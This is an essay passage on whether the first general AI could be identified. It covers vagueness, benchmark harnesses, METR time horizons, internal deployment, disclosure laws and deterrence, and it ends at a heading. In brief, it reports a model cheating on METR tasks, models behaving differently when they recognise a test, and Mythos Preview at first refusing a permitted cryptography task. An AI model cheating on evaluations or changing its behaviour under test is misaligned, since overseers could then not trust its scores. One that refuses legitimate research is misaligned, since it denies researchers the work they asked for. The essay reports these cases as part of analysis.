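Deciding which project was first would be much harder if the four agents in the financial example belonged to four companies. The owner of Agent A could claim to be first because A organised the work. But if the task fails whenever any one of the four is missing, each owner can say that its agent was essential. Asking whether an agent could be replaced doesn't settle the matter either. If ten other companies sold agents as good as D at running code, the network could do without D but would still need an agent of that kind. The four agents also wouldn't count as the work of a single project, because nobody would have directed the training of all four. The most accurate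 answer would be that no project was first.

The companies' own tests would miss the change, because each company would test only its own agent, find that it couldn't produce the report alone, and correctly conclude that it wasn't general. Tomašev and colleagues suggest testing the network instead, by checking whether groups of agents routinely solve problems that no member can solve alone, in enough fields to count as general. Someone would need permission to run such tests on several companies' systems at once. The network's members might also change from one task to the next, so a network that passed the tests might no longer exist a month later.

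The network might also include people. Tomašev and colleagues would still call it a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it set its own objectives and hired people only for narrow jobs or physical work. The first general system could then include human contractors who did not know they were part of it.

A patchwork with no first project could still lead to one actor dominating. Drexler thought automated AI research was compatible with both centralised and decentralised development, and that faster progress could concentrate capabilities. A company that ran the main orchestrator, or the directory that agents used to find one another, could favour its own agents and cut off competitors. It might gain decisive power over the network without training most of the systems in it.

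## Is there an exact point at which an AI becomes general?

Even if one company builds a system by itself, there may be no single day on which it becomes general. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone* that AGI is "unobservable" because no level of capability has any special significance. If AGI were as momentous as people expect, they ask, shouldn't it be obvious when somebody has built it? They published the essay in May 2025, soon after OpenAI's o3 revived the argument about whether AGI already existed. They also doubt that being first is worth much.

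### The contrast with the atomic bomb

Narayanan and Kapoor think it is misleading to compare the goal of general AI to that of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, as companies and politicians often do. The bomb's explosion left no doubt that it worked. It also had immediate effects, helping to end the Second World War and changing the balance of power between countries for a long time afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor expect general AI to have neither property, since its effects would come slowly, as people found uses for it. A government that started a "Manhattan Project for AGI" could not know when it had succeeded or how much more to spend.

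But how important an event is doesn't determine whether anyone can observe when it happens. A car's odometer passes 100,000 kilometres at an exact moment with no effect on the car, while no historian can name the day the Industrial Revolution began, even though it transformed the world. So even if general AI has no sudden effects, somebody might still be able to date its arrival. Narayanan and Kapoor's better argument for calling its arrival unobservable is that every definition of general AI has problems.

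### Three kinds of definition

Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions of AGI by whether they depend on a system's impact on the world, its internal workings or its behaviour in tests.

OpenAI defines general AI by its impact, as AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this describes the state of the world more than it describes an AI. Whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients. Narayanan and Kapoor think people shouldn't and won't, so the AI couldn't do the job however capable it was. No laboratory could imitate real work well enough to show beforehand whether an AI met the definition, so people would find out only after AI had spread through the economy.

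The medical example is weaker than it looks, because a surgeon who loses her licence still knows how to operate, and an AI could likewise have an ability that nobody lets it use. But the ability would be hard to confirm without letting the AI try, so the objection shows that this kind of general AI would be difficult to observe.

Other researchers care about how a system works internally, such as whether it understands cause and effect or learns as people do. They can't observe this directly, so they test behaviour instead, as the Turing test does with conversation. Sooner or later, somebody builds a system that passes such a test without having the internal properties it was meant to detect.

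Definitions based on behaviour usually rely on benchmark scores, which developers can raise without making a system more useful. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a much more competent version of OpenAI's o3 that still can't learn a new skill from experience unless its developer retrains it. If asked to play chess, it would download a chess program and beat everyone. It would plausibly meet some definitions of AGI, but they expect it would still fail badly at many real tasks.

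People also can't simply rely on recognising general AI when they see it. Some commentators thought o3 was a big enough advance to count as general AI, while others saw a marginal improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor guess that the two groups were thinking of different kinds of work. Toner compares AGI to a "fuzzy cloud". From far away, everyone could point towards it and be understood. Today's systems are inside the cloud, so they meet some people's definitions but fall well short of others'.

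### Grains of wheat and steps of training

Philosophers call a word vague if it has clear cases but no clear boundary. The classic puzzle about such words is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap and usually credited to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) sets it out like this:

1. One grain of wheat does not make a heap.
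2. If one grain does not make a heap, then two grains don't.
3. If two grains don't make a heap, then three don't, and so on up to a million.
4. Therefore a million grains of wheat do not make a heap.

Each step seems right, because a single grain is too small a difference to matter, but the conclusion is false.

The same argument applies to AI. Training changes a model's parameters in a long series of small steps, and a developer could save a copy after each one. The first copy, with random parameters, is not general. If no single step can turn a narrow model into a general one, then no copy is general, however capable the last one is. But if the last copy is clearly general, the same premise "proves" that the untrained copy was general too.

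Something must be wrong with the reasoning, and philosophers disagree about what. Epistemicists think one of the steps is false, because a sharp boundary separates heaps from other piles, though nobody can find out where it is. Timothy Williamson, one of the view's main defenders, thinks the boundary depends on how speakers are disposed to use the word, which nobody can know in full. He adds that knowing whether a pile is a heap requires a margin for error. People can know that a pile is a heap only if a pile with one grain fewer is also a heap, so anyone who correctly classifies a pile at the boundary has been lucky. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even the theory's supporters admit it is hard to believe.

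Most theorists of vagueness think it comes from the meanings of words, and that no fact determines which grain turns a pile into a heap. Supervaluationists, who hold one version of this view, consider every reasonable way of making a word precise. They count a statement as true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. "This pile is a heap" can therefore be neither true nor false, but "this pile either is a heap or isn't" is always true, because it holds however "heap" is made precise.

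The philosopher Susanne Bobzien argues that nobody can tell exactly where the borderline zone starts and ends. If she is right, a historian could name a period when an AI's status was unclear, instead of a day when it became general, but could not give that period exact dates.

### When a vague threshold still has a winner

For an epistemicist, some project is the first to build general AI, unless two cross the boundary at the same instant. If two projects cross it close together, nobody may ever know which was first. If no boundary exists, there may be no fact about which was first. Suppose two people bet on which project will be first. An epistemicist would say that one of them had won, even if nobody could find out which one, while a supervaluationist might say that neither had.

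In some races, however, vagueness doesn't affect which project is first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone measures AI on a single scale and that reasonable people put the threshold for general AI anywhere from 70 to 90. Project A reaches 70 in January and 90 in June, and Project B reaches each score exactly two months after A. Neither project has an exact date for becoming general, but A is first wherever in that range the threshold is set. A supervaluationist can say without qualification that A is first, and an epistemicist can know it without knowing where the hidden boundary is.

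Even without an exact threshold, people may still be able to name the first general AI. The order becomes unclear when different systems come first under different reasonable thresholds, which is much more likely when their abilities are uneven.

### Two projects with uneven abilities

In this illustration, general AI depends on five abilities. Project A reaches human level in them at months 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, and Project B at months 8, 8, 9, 9 and 10.

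| Abilities required | A qualifies | B qualifies | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | Month 1 | Month 8 | A, by 7 months |
| Any two | Month 2 | Month 8 | A, by 6 months |
| Any three | Month 3 | Month 9 | A, by 6 months |
| Any four | Month 4 | Month 9 | A, by 5 months |
| All five | Month 20 | Month 10 | B, by 10 months |

Someone who thinks four abilities are enough will say that A won easily, while someone who requires all five will say that B won by an even larger margin. More evidence wouldn't settle their disagreement, because both already know every date exactly.

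People might also require particular abilities instead of a certain number. There are 31 possible lists of one or more of the five abilities. B is first to complete the 16 lists that include A's slow ability, and A is first to complete the other 15. To be first on every list, A would have needed to reach human level in its slow ability before B did.

Real systems have gaps like A's. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The tests may differ in difficulty, so the gap between the scores is only a rough sign of unevenness. A similar pattern appears in real work. Hong gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two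 scored about the same on Epoch AI's index.

### One model with two scores

Test conditions can matter as much as the choice of abilities to test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and rules, and then plan how to win. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

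The difference comes from the harness. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features for long tasks, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress the record when it gets long. ARC Prize tested both at six settings for how much the model reasons.

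| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If the pass mark were 90%, Astra would pass at every setting with the adapter and fail at every setting with the standard harness. The standard harness gives a fairer comparison between companies, while the adapter better shows what the model can do with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize reports both results but believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. Astra did not meet that criterion, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

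ARC Prize's definition of AGI requires a system to learn any human skill as efficiently as a person, which raises the question of how to measure efficiency. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, but it was much less efficient with money. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or at least $139 a game, since the benchmark has only 135 games. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed.

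The scores also show that progress between released models can be far from gradual. The blogger ddxgz reported in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* that, in the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. At any pass mark from 1% to 60%, both of them fail and Astra, at its best setting, passes with either harness. If a single release made a jump like that in every important ability at once, people could agree that it was the first general AI while still disagreeing about the definition. But OpenAI probably had intermediate versions of Astra internally, so a jump between releases doesn't show that the crossing itself was sudden.

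### Half the time or four times in five

Reliability is another thing that a definition has to specify. METR measures models by their time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that a model can complete with a given success rate. It doesn't measure how long the model works, since models are usually several times faster than people. As described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the researchers estimate how long experts take on more than a hundred software tasks, run each model on the tasks, and fit a logistic curve to the results. If *t* is the time an expert needs and *h* is the model's 50% horizon, the probability of success is

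1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ).

A larger *b* means success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the value of *t* at which the formula gives 0.8. According to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those figures imply that *b* is about 0.8. Extending the same curve to 99% reliability would give a horizon of about half a minute.

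Which company leads can also depend on the success rate. Just before GPT-5 came out, xAI's Grok 4 had the longest 50% horizon, at 1 hour 50 minutes, compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3. At 80%, o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tied for the longest horizon, at 20 minutes. The first company to reach a given horizon that summer could therefore have depended on which success rate was used.

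This reversal is weaker evidence than it seems. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) warns that the 80% figure isn't a fully independent measurement. The curve has only two parameters, so doing better on very long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need about 300 highly varied tasks of each length, with almost no faulty ones. Some jobs are worth handing to an AI only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time, so the reliability most relevant to replacing people is the hardest to measure.

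The estimates are also imprecise. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.5's successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If general AI required a horizon of one eight-hour working day, these figures couldn't establish whether either model met that requirement.

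For a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the answer depended on how METR treated cheating. METR (2026) detected more cheating from it than from any other public model it had tested in the same harness. The model's horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

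All these figures are for software and closely related work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. Ordinary work inside AI companies may also be harder. Naam (2026) calculated in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that 80% horizons inferred from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI saw in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. Models did worse when answers couldn't be checked automatically. For example, Newsroom America reported that they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

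More and better tasks would narrow the confidence intervals, but they couldn't settle whether an AI must succeed half the time or 99% of the time to count as general, or whether it must be able to make coffee.

### Agreeing on a test

A fixed test would avoid much of this trouble. Williamson (2016) points out that defining "heap" by an exact number of grains would remove the puzzle. Similarly, the AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten very different tasks and said that completing at least eight would be strong evidence that an AI was general. Under that rule, the first general AI is the first system to complete eight of the tasks, and it becomes general on the day it completes the eighth.

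An exact threshold for general AI would work like the legal age of adulthood. People mature gradually, but the law makes them adults on a particular birthday, and the rule is useful because everybody knows it beforehand. However, the first of two people to turn 18 isn't necessarily the first to mature.

The test would have to specify details such as the harness, the number of attempts, the required reliability and what counts as cheating. It would also have to stay the same. In January, METR (2026) increased its set of tasks from 170 to 228, and the estimated horizons of existing models changed, mostly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs. OpenAI also revised five of its published figures for GPT-6 Astra after launch, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

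Testing also takes time, usually at least one or two weeks for a METR evaluation. In early 2026, the three leading American companies reached the same score on Epoch AI's index within two weeks of one another. Unless the test recorded when each model first had the ability, the order of the results could reflect the order of testing.

Once those details are settled, a fixed test can identify a winner and a date. But it can't show that the winner was the first general AI in any broader sense, and people who wanted a different test would have no reason to accept the result. The AGI Society compared a long list of proposed tests, from Turing's imitation game to tests based on human jobs, and found that none was generally accepted. The first AI to pass nearly all of them would have a much better claim than the first to pass just one.

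### Whether a narrower threshold would be sharper

Some people would stop trying to say when AI becomes general and use a narrower milestone instead. Toner's suggestions include fully automated AI research and AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy or chips. Both are reached when human involvement falls to zero, which is a less arbitrary threshold than "most cognitive tasks".

Reaching zero could also matter in practice, because it would remove human labour as a bottleneck. If people still had to do a hundredth of the work at their old pace, research could speed up at most a hundredfold. But a shortage of computing power might limit research long before the last hundredth was automated, and then automating the rest would make little difference. People would also still disagree about what counts as human involvement. For example, a company might keep a person to approve each experiment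 for safety even though the research no longer needed one.

Anthropic's policy on AI-accelerated research shows that people can dispute when a threshold was reached even if it looks exact. The company meets the policy's threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November 2026, Anthropic said it might "imminently meet" this condition. Cotra concluded from METR's report on the company that it already had, a few days before Anthropic itself said so. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from roughly 1.3 to 3, as Mowshowitz summarises it, so the measurements couldn't show when progress had passed twice the earlier rate.

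Narayanan and Kapoor make a partial exception for recursive self-improvement. They accept that it might have some sudden effects if it is possible, and they think the world needs early warning of it.

Self-improvement is also where the comparison with the atomic bomb works best. A bomb has a real threshold, where each neutron leads to exactly one more (*k* = 1). Yudkowsky's model of the returns on AI research has the same threshold, which would be an exact boundary even if nobody ever agreed on a definition of general AI. Physicists could measure *k* in a reactor by counting neutrons, but nobody can yet measure it for AI research with anything like that precision. Progress with *k* just above 1 would at first look almost the same as progress with *k* just below it, so the crossing could be months in the past by the time the difference was clear in the data.

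## Would outsiders notice the crossing?

Suppose the crossing has an exact date and everyone accepts one test for it. On that date, probably only employees of the company that built the system could use it. Outsiders would find out when the company told them, unless someone leaked the news or they worked it out from indirect signs first.

### How far ahead the internal models are

Companies use new models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, a practice called internal deployment. They need the time to test a model, train it to refuse harmful requests and make it cheaper to run. In *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), Acharya and Delaney point out that competition gives companies another reason to wait, because a model that speeds up AI research is most valuable to its owner while competitors can't use it.

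The delay has varied a good deal. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures below for GPT-4, GPT-5 and Mythos Preview. The o1 figure comes from Buck Shlegeris's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, and the o3 figure comes from the America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*.

| Model | Period | Length |
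|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Internal use before its release in March 2023 | About 6 months |
| o1 | First known work on the method until release in September 2024 | About 10 months |
| o3 | Announcement in December 2024 until release | 4 months |
| GPT-5 | METR's testing before release in August 2025 | 3 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use before its announcement in April 2026 | 6 weeks |

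These periods aren't strictly comparable, and OpenAI may have used GPT-5 internally for longer than the three weeks it gave METR. Shlegeris, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, thinks competition has made companies release models sooner. He expects the delay to grow again if AI research puts one company clearly ahead, because that company would face less pressure to release.

A developer that delays a release may also have no lead in ability, since a competitor may release something just as good in the meantime. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, estimates that internal models were about two months ahead of the public frontier in early 2026, but it doesn't explain how it got the figure. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), one outsider's guesses about the situation at the start of April, puts the 80% time horizon of the best public models at slightly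 over an hour and that of the best internal ones at slightly under two hours. Horizons were doubling about every seven months in 2025, and this difference is less than one doubling, so the gap would be under seven months at that rate, or under three and a half months if horizons were doubling twice as fast by 2026.

Shlegeris guesses that, for safety work, the private information he would get as an employee of a leading company is about as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future. He doubts that employees now learn about new capabilities much sooner than outsiders do. Two or three months is therefore a reasonable guess for the gap between insiders and outsiders in early 2026, but nobody has published a measurement.

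Even a gap that short could hide which project was first, because the leading American companies were only two to eleven weeks apart that winter. Suppose Company A's system becomes general on 1 March and A releases it ten weeks later, on 10 May. Company B's system becomes general on 1 April and B releases it three weeks later, on 22 April. The public would see B's system first, although A's became general a month earlier.

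The same delay would also hide more if AI sped up research, just as a lead of a given length would be worth more.

### Why a release doesn't close the gap

Outsiders can fall behind a company's own staff in five ways:

1. The company never releases its best model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws on its own.
2. The company releases the model late.
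3. The company adds safeguards that weaken the public version. Anthropic's Fable 5 is a version of Mythos 5 with reduced abilities in cybersecurity, biology, AI research and some other fields.
4. Outsiders can't afford to run the model as much as employees do, or they reach the company's limits on use.
5. Outsiders lack ways of getting the most out of the model, such as training it further for a particular task.

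Safeguards on AI research make it harder for outsiders to judge the ability most likely to widen a lead. Someone who tested only Fable 5 might conclude that Anthropic's AI was a mediocre researcher, when Mythos 5 was a much better one.

Some researchers expect companies to stop releasing their best models. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 people gave a clear answer about what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and a fifth expected a public release. One participant thought a company would train a large model, distil cheaper models from it and sell only those. Others expected leaks, a culture of boasting and the need for revenue to make the capabilities public.

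Outsiders don't always test the best model they can get, either. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, includes about 4,000 papers whose authors tested one model even though its developer had already released a stronger one at around the same time. The stronger model led by a median of 12.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with an average gap of 8 points between the best open-weight and closed models in early 2026. Outsiders who relied on academic papers would therefore be slow to learn that a system had become general.

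### What outsiders learn from unreleased models

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had already told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they won't publish their methods. They are also withholding the exact dates of the discoveries, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (The Rupture Brief, 2026), and have not named the affected algorithms.

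The public learned on a single day that two companies had models that could help make such discoveries. Even if one company had had its model months before the other, the joint announcement would have looked the same. If two companies built general AI and consulted a government before announcing it, outsiders might wrongly conclude that both had built it at the same time.

Secrecy was reasonable in this case, because a published method would help attackers. The companies don't keep everything secret. Anthropic, for example, had recently published papers on a different kind of cryptography, based on mathematical structures called lattices. Earlier in the year, Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK, a lattice-based scheme for digital signatures. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, gave advance copies of its findings to the US government and industry partners, and made the attack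 public in July.

Cryptographers can check the HAWK attack without access to the model that found it, so a published result is good evidence, but of only one ability. Readers can't tell from a correct attack how many failed attempts the company left out, how long the model had been able to find such attacks, or whether it could also plan a building project or learn a new job.

Sometimes a company has more to gain by announcing early. OpenAI announced its olympiad gold-medal score in July 2025, months before it planned to release the model. A company that thought it had built the first general AI might announce it to attract fame, investors and recruits. But if its main advantage was having the only AI that could do research, it might prefer to keep that secret from competitors.

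### What a developer could miss

A company might also have a general AI without realising it, because a model's abilities appear only when people give it the right task, instructions and tools. Anthropic's cryptography research shows how easily a tester could miss an ability. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* reports that Mythos Preview at first refused to look for an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption standard. It found a new attack after a researcher built a harness for the task. In the HAWK project, one Mythos agent dismissed the successful idea as infeasible before another made it work.

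The researcher didn't need to supply much expertise. He was not a specialist in lattice cryptography, and Willison (2026) says the main human contribution was encouraging the model not to give up and to find something worth publishing. A tester who stopped at the first refusal would have concluded that the model couldn't do the task.

Thorough testing is expensive, though. The HAWK attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing at Anthropic's public prices. At that price, testing a thousand abilities would cost about $100 million, so a company has to choose which to test and could overlook one that nobody expected.

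Ordinary benchmarks cost less to run, but they stop being informative once models get nearly everything right. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) warns that this may be happening to RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, two tests that forecasters use to track progress towards automated AI research. If one model scores 97% and its successor 99%, the successor could be slightly or vastly better. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently during it, which makes any score harder to interpret.

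Tests can also make a company think it has crossed when it hasn't, because AI looks most capable on the tasks that are easiest to test. *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that in April 2026 the best models could often complete tasks that would take an expert months if a computer could easily check the answer. On ordinary engineering tasks inside an AI company that took around five hours, weighted by value, they matched a company engineer about half the time. These are guesses, but they fit METR's finding that models do worse when answers are hard to check.

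Even when somebody in the company knows, many of the staff may not, because AI companies restrict sensitive information to the people who need it. Shlegeris estimates that an ordinary technical employee has somewhat more than half of the private information that the chief executive has and a well-connected outsider lacks. Only a few dozen people in the company might therefore know.

### What companies have to disclose

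Governments have begun to require information about internal models, but mainly to manage catastrophic risks. A company doesn't have to report that a system has become general.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is the clearest of the rules. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use. They must also send the state confidential summaries of their assessments, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. But the law requires a public report on a new model only when the developer makes the model available to someone outside the company. New York has a very similar law.

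The European Union's AI Act is less explicit. It covers systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", which probably includes internal deployment. Companies can also sign an EU code of practice to show that they comply with the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Signatories must report how they use a model, including any use to develop other models, and must treat the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of serious risk.

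Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, find three weaknesses in these rules:

- **Coverage is unclear.** Under California's law, developers must review their safety measures before using a model "extensively internally", but the law doesn't define "extensively". The EU's most detailed reports are due when a company puts a model on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators mainly get a general description of the company's safety procedures.
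- **Internal models keep changing.** A company might assess a model in January, train it a little more every day in February, and judge each change too small to report. By March the model could be much more capable.
- **Regulators can't check what they are told.** California gets summaries, not the underlying test results, and has no independent way to verify them. Regulators also can't ask for details of a model if they don't know it exists.

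Quarterly summaries could also come too late. If a model became general just after one summary, it might not appear in another for three months, which is about as long as the estimated gap between internal and public models. Even then, the summary would be confidential.

Charnock and colleagues object that neither California's law nor the EU code specifies what companies should disclose about a model's abilities. They want companies to report the model's scores on a few public tests, how long it works without human direction, and the share of the company's computing that goes to internal models. These figures would help regulators and auditors, at least, determine when a crossing happened. Companies would probably withhold some of them from the public to protect trade secrets.

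American federal policy leaves a similar gap. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that lets companies volunteer powerful models for up to 30 days of government testing before giving them to trusted partners. The America First Policy Institute warns that this covers only models that companies plan to release. The government knows very little about Safe Superintelligence, a company co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, because it has never released a model. If that company reached general AI first, the usual comparisons of public models would not show it.

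### Deterrence between rival states

Governments can also spy on AI projects abroad. The theory of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) depends on governments being able to detect a rival's progress. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that no major power would let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence, because the rival could dominate everyone else, or lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Each power would therefore sabotage any rival project that seemed close to success and, knowing this, none would try to win outright. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

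Sabotage could start small, with spies stealing a project's plans or an insider corrupting its training data. If that failed, a state might openly attack data centres or their power stations with computer viruses, and eventually with missiles. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, but under MAIM the sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so a state must know roughly how close its rival is.

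Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this would be fairly easy, since an unknown flaw in iPhones or in the messaging service Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons for doubt:

1. Spies can count chips and data centres, but those are poor guides to progress that comes from better algorithms or data. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials even though their intelligence agencies were watching China's AI industry.
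2. A breakthrough could happen faster than a government could recognise it and decide what to do.
3. Many companies, some with several sites, are working on advanced AI, so spies would have a lot to watch.
4. Spying could itself cause a crisis, especially as agents who can monitor a project can also steal its methods.

A government could then miss a real bid for superintelligence, or mistakenly attack a harmless project, such as a national cloud computing service that needed many chips.

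False alarms could be common even if the spies were good at their work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they investigate 100 suspicious projects, of which five are real attempts to build superintelligence. They recognise 90% of the real ones and wrongly raise the alarm over 10% of the others. On average, they would raise 14 alarms, of which 9.5 would be false. A government that attacked after every alarm would be mistaken roughly two times in three.

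Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They think states would watch and threaten one another anyway, and that agreed inspections and a known order of escalation would make mistakes less likely. They reject "AGI" as a trigger for sabotage because the term is too vague. Their trigger is a huge fleet of AIs building the next generation of AI without people. They expect superintelligence to take months to years from that point, which would leave time to respond.

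The reply is convincing about where the danger comes from, but it doesn't make detection easier. A data centre doing automated research looks much like one serving customers, and a spy would need access to the company's records to find out whether people were still directing the work. The time left to respond also depends on how long detection takes. If it took two months, a rival would have 22 months left to act in a two-year race to superintelligence but only one month in a three-month race.

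Inspectors could distinguish research from customer service if states let them in. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that AI inspectors could examine a project's code and report only whether the project was breaking an agreement, without revealing its secrets. They call this speculative, and states would have to trust the inspecting AI.

### The signs that remain

The largest physical signs are the data centres used to train leading models, which use enormous amounts of electricity and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* describes its public tracking of these centres, and anyone can use such data to estimate how much computing a company has put into a model.

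*My picture of the present in AI* includes an estimate of this kind for Mythos, which its author mentioned by name before Anthropic announced it. The author started from an Amazon data centre with about 500,000 chips, capable in principle of 1.7 × 10²⁷ operations a month. If Anthropic used a third of the chips for three months and got 30% of their theoretical speed, it would have trained the model with

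1.7 × 10²⁷ × 3 × ⅓ × 0.3 ≈ 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

A reader who assumed different chips and better efficiency got 1.3 × 10²⁷, more than twice as much. Such estimates can show that a company has probably trained an unusually large model, but they give only a rough idea of what the model can do.

Spending is also visible, especially when companies have to publish accounts. A more useful sign would be how a company divides its computing power between customers and its own research. If it turned away paying customers to give its AI researchers more, outsiders could infer that it valued the research very highly. But companies rarely publish that division, and a company might also turn customers away just to train a larger model.

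Leaks are another reason to doubt that a secret could last as long as the secret of Colossus did. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and obtained details of how the company designed its models. In July 2025 an American government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Leaks like these are irregular, though, and easy to misread. Rumours about Q*, OpenAI's early work on reasoning, circulated in November 2023, but outsiders couldn't judge its importance until they saw o1 ten months later.

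Outside audits could provide better evidence, but they depend on the companies' permission. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023, and METR worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three covered open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Nobody can independently test a secret model that way. Even a developer that cooperates can limit what the public learns, as Anthropic did by redacting parts of METR's study of faster AI research.

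To identify the first general AI, an auditor would need access to every serious candidate, because knowing when one company's system crossed wouldn't show whether another had crossed earlier. If companies kept dated copies of their internal models and harnesses, an auditor could run the same tests on all of them a year later. That could establish the order even if no outsider had noticed the crossing when it happened.

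## Has the first general AI already been announced?

Several prominent people have said that general AI already exists, but they meant different systems, and none of their claims has been widely accepted. The claims are a useful test of whether people would recognise the first general AI, because outsiders could try most of the systems.

### Early claims

When OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 on 16 April 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen asked on his blog whether that was "AGI day" and said he thought it was. He suggested that doubters ask o3 lots of questions and then consider how much cleverer they had expected AGI to be. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, was more cautious. He wrote of "jagged AGI", a system that is better than experts at some tasks but unreliable at others that people find easy. Both were judging from their own use of the model.

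The next claims came from people with money in the industry. Early in 2026 the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital wrote in an essay, quoted by treeofwoe in *Well, That Happened Fast*, that "AGI is here, now". The firm called agents that can keep working on a long task "functionally AGI", but admitted that the definition of AGI was elusive.

In March Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman, "I think we've achieved AGI." Fortune (2026) reported that Fridman had proposed an unusual test, whether an AI could start a technology company and make it worth $1 billion. Huang pointed out that the company wouldn't have to stay that valuable: "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever." One popular app could briefly make a company worth that much, so an AI might pass the test with far fewer abilities than most definitions of AGI require.

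### What OpenAI said about Astra

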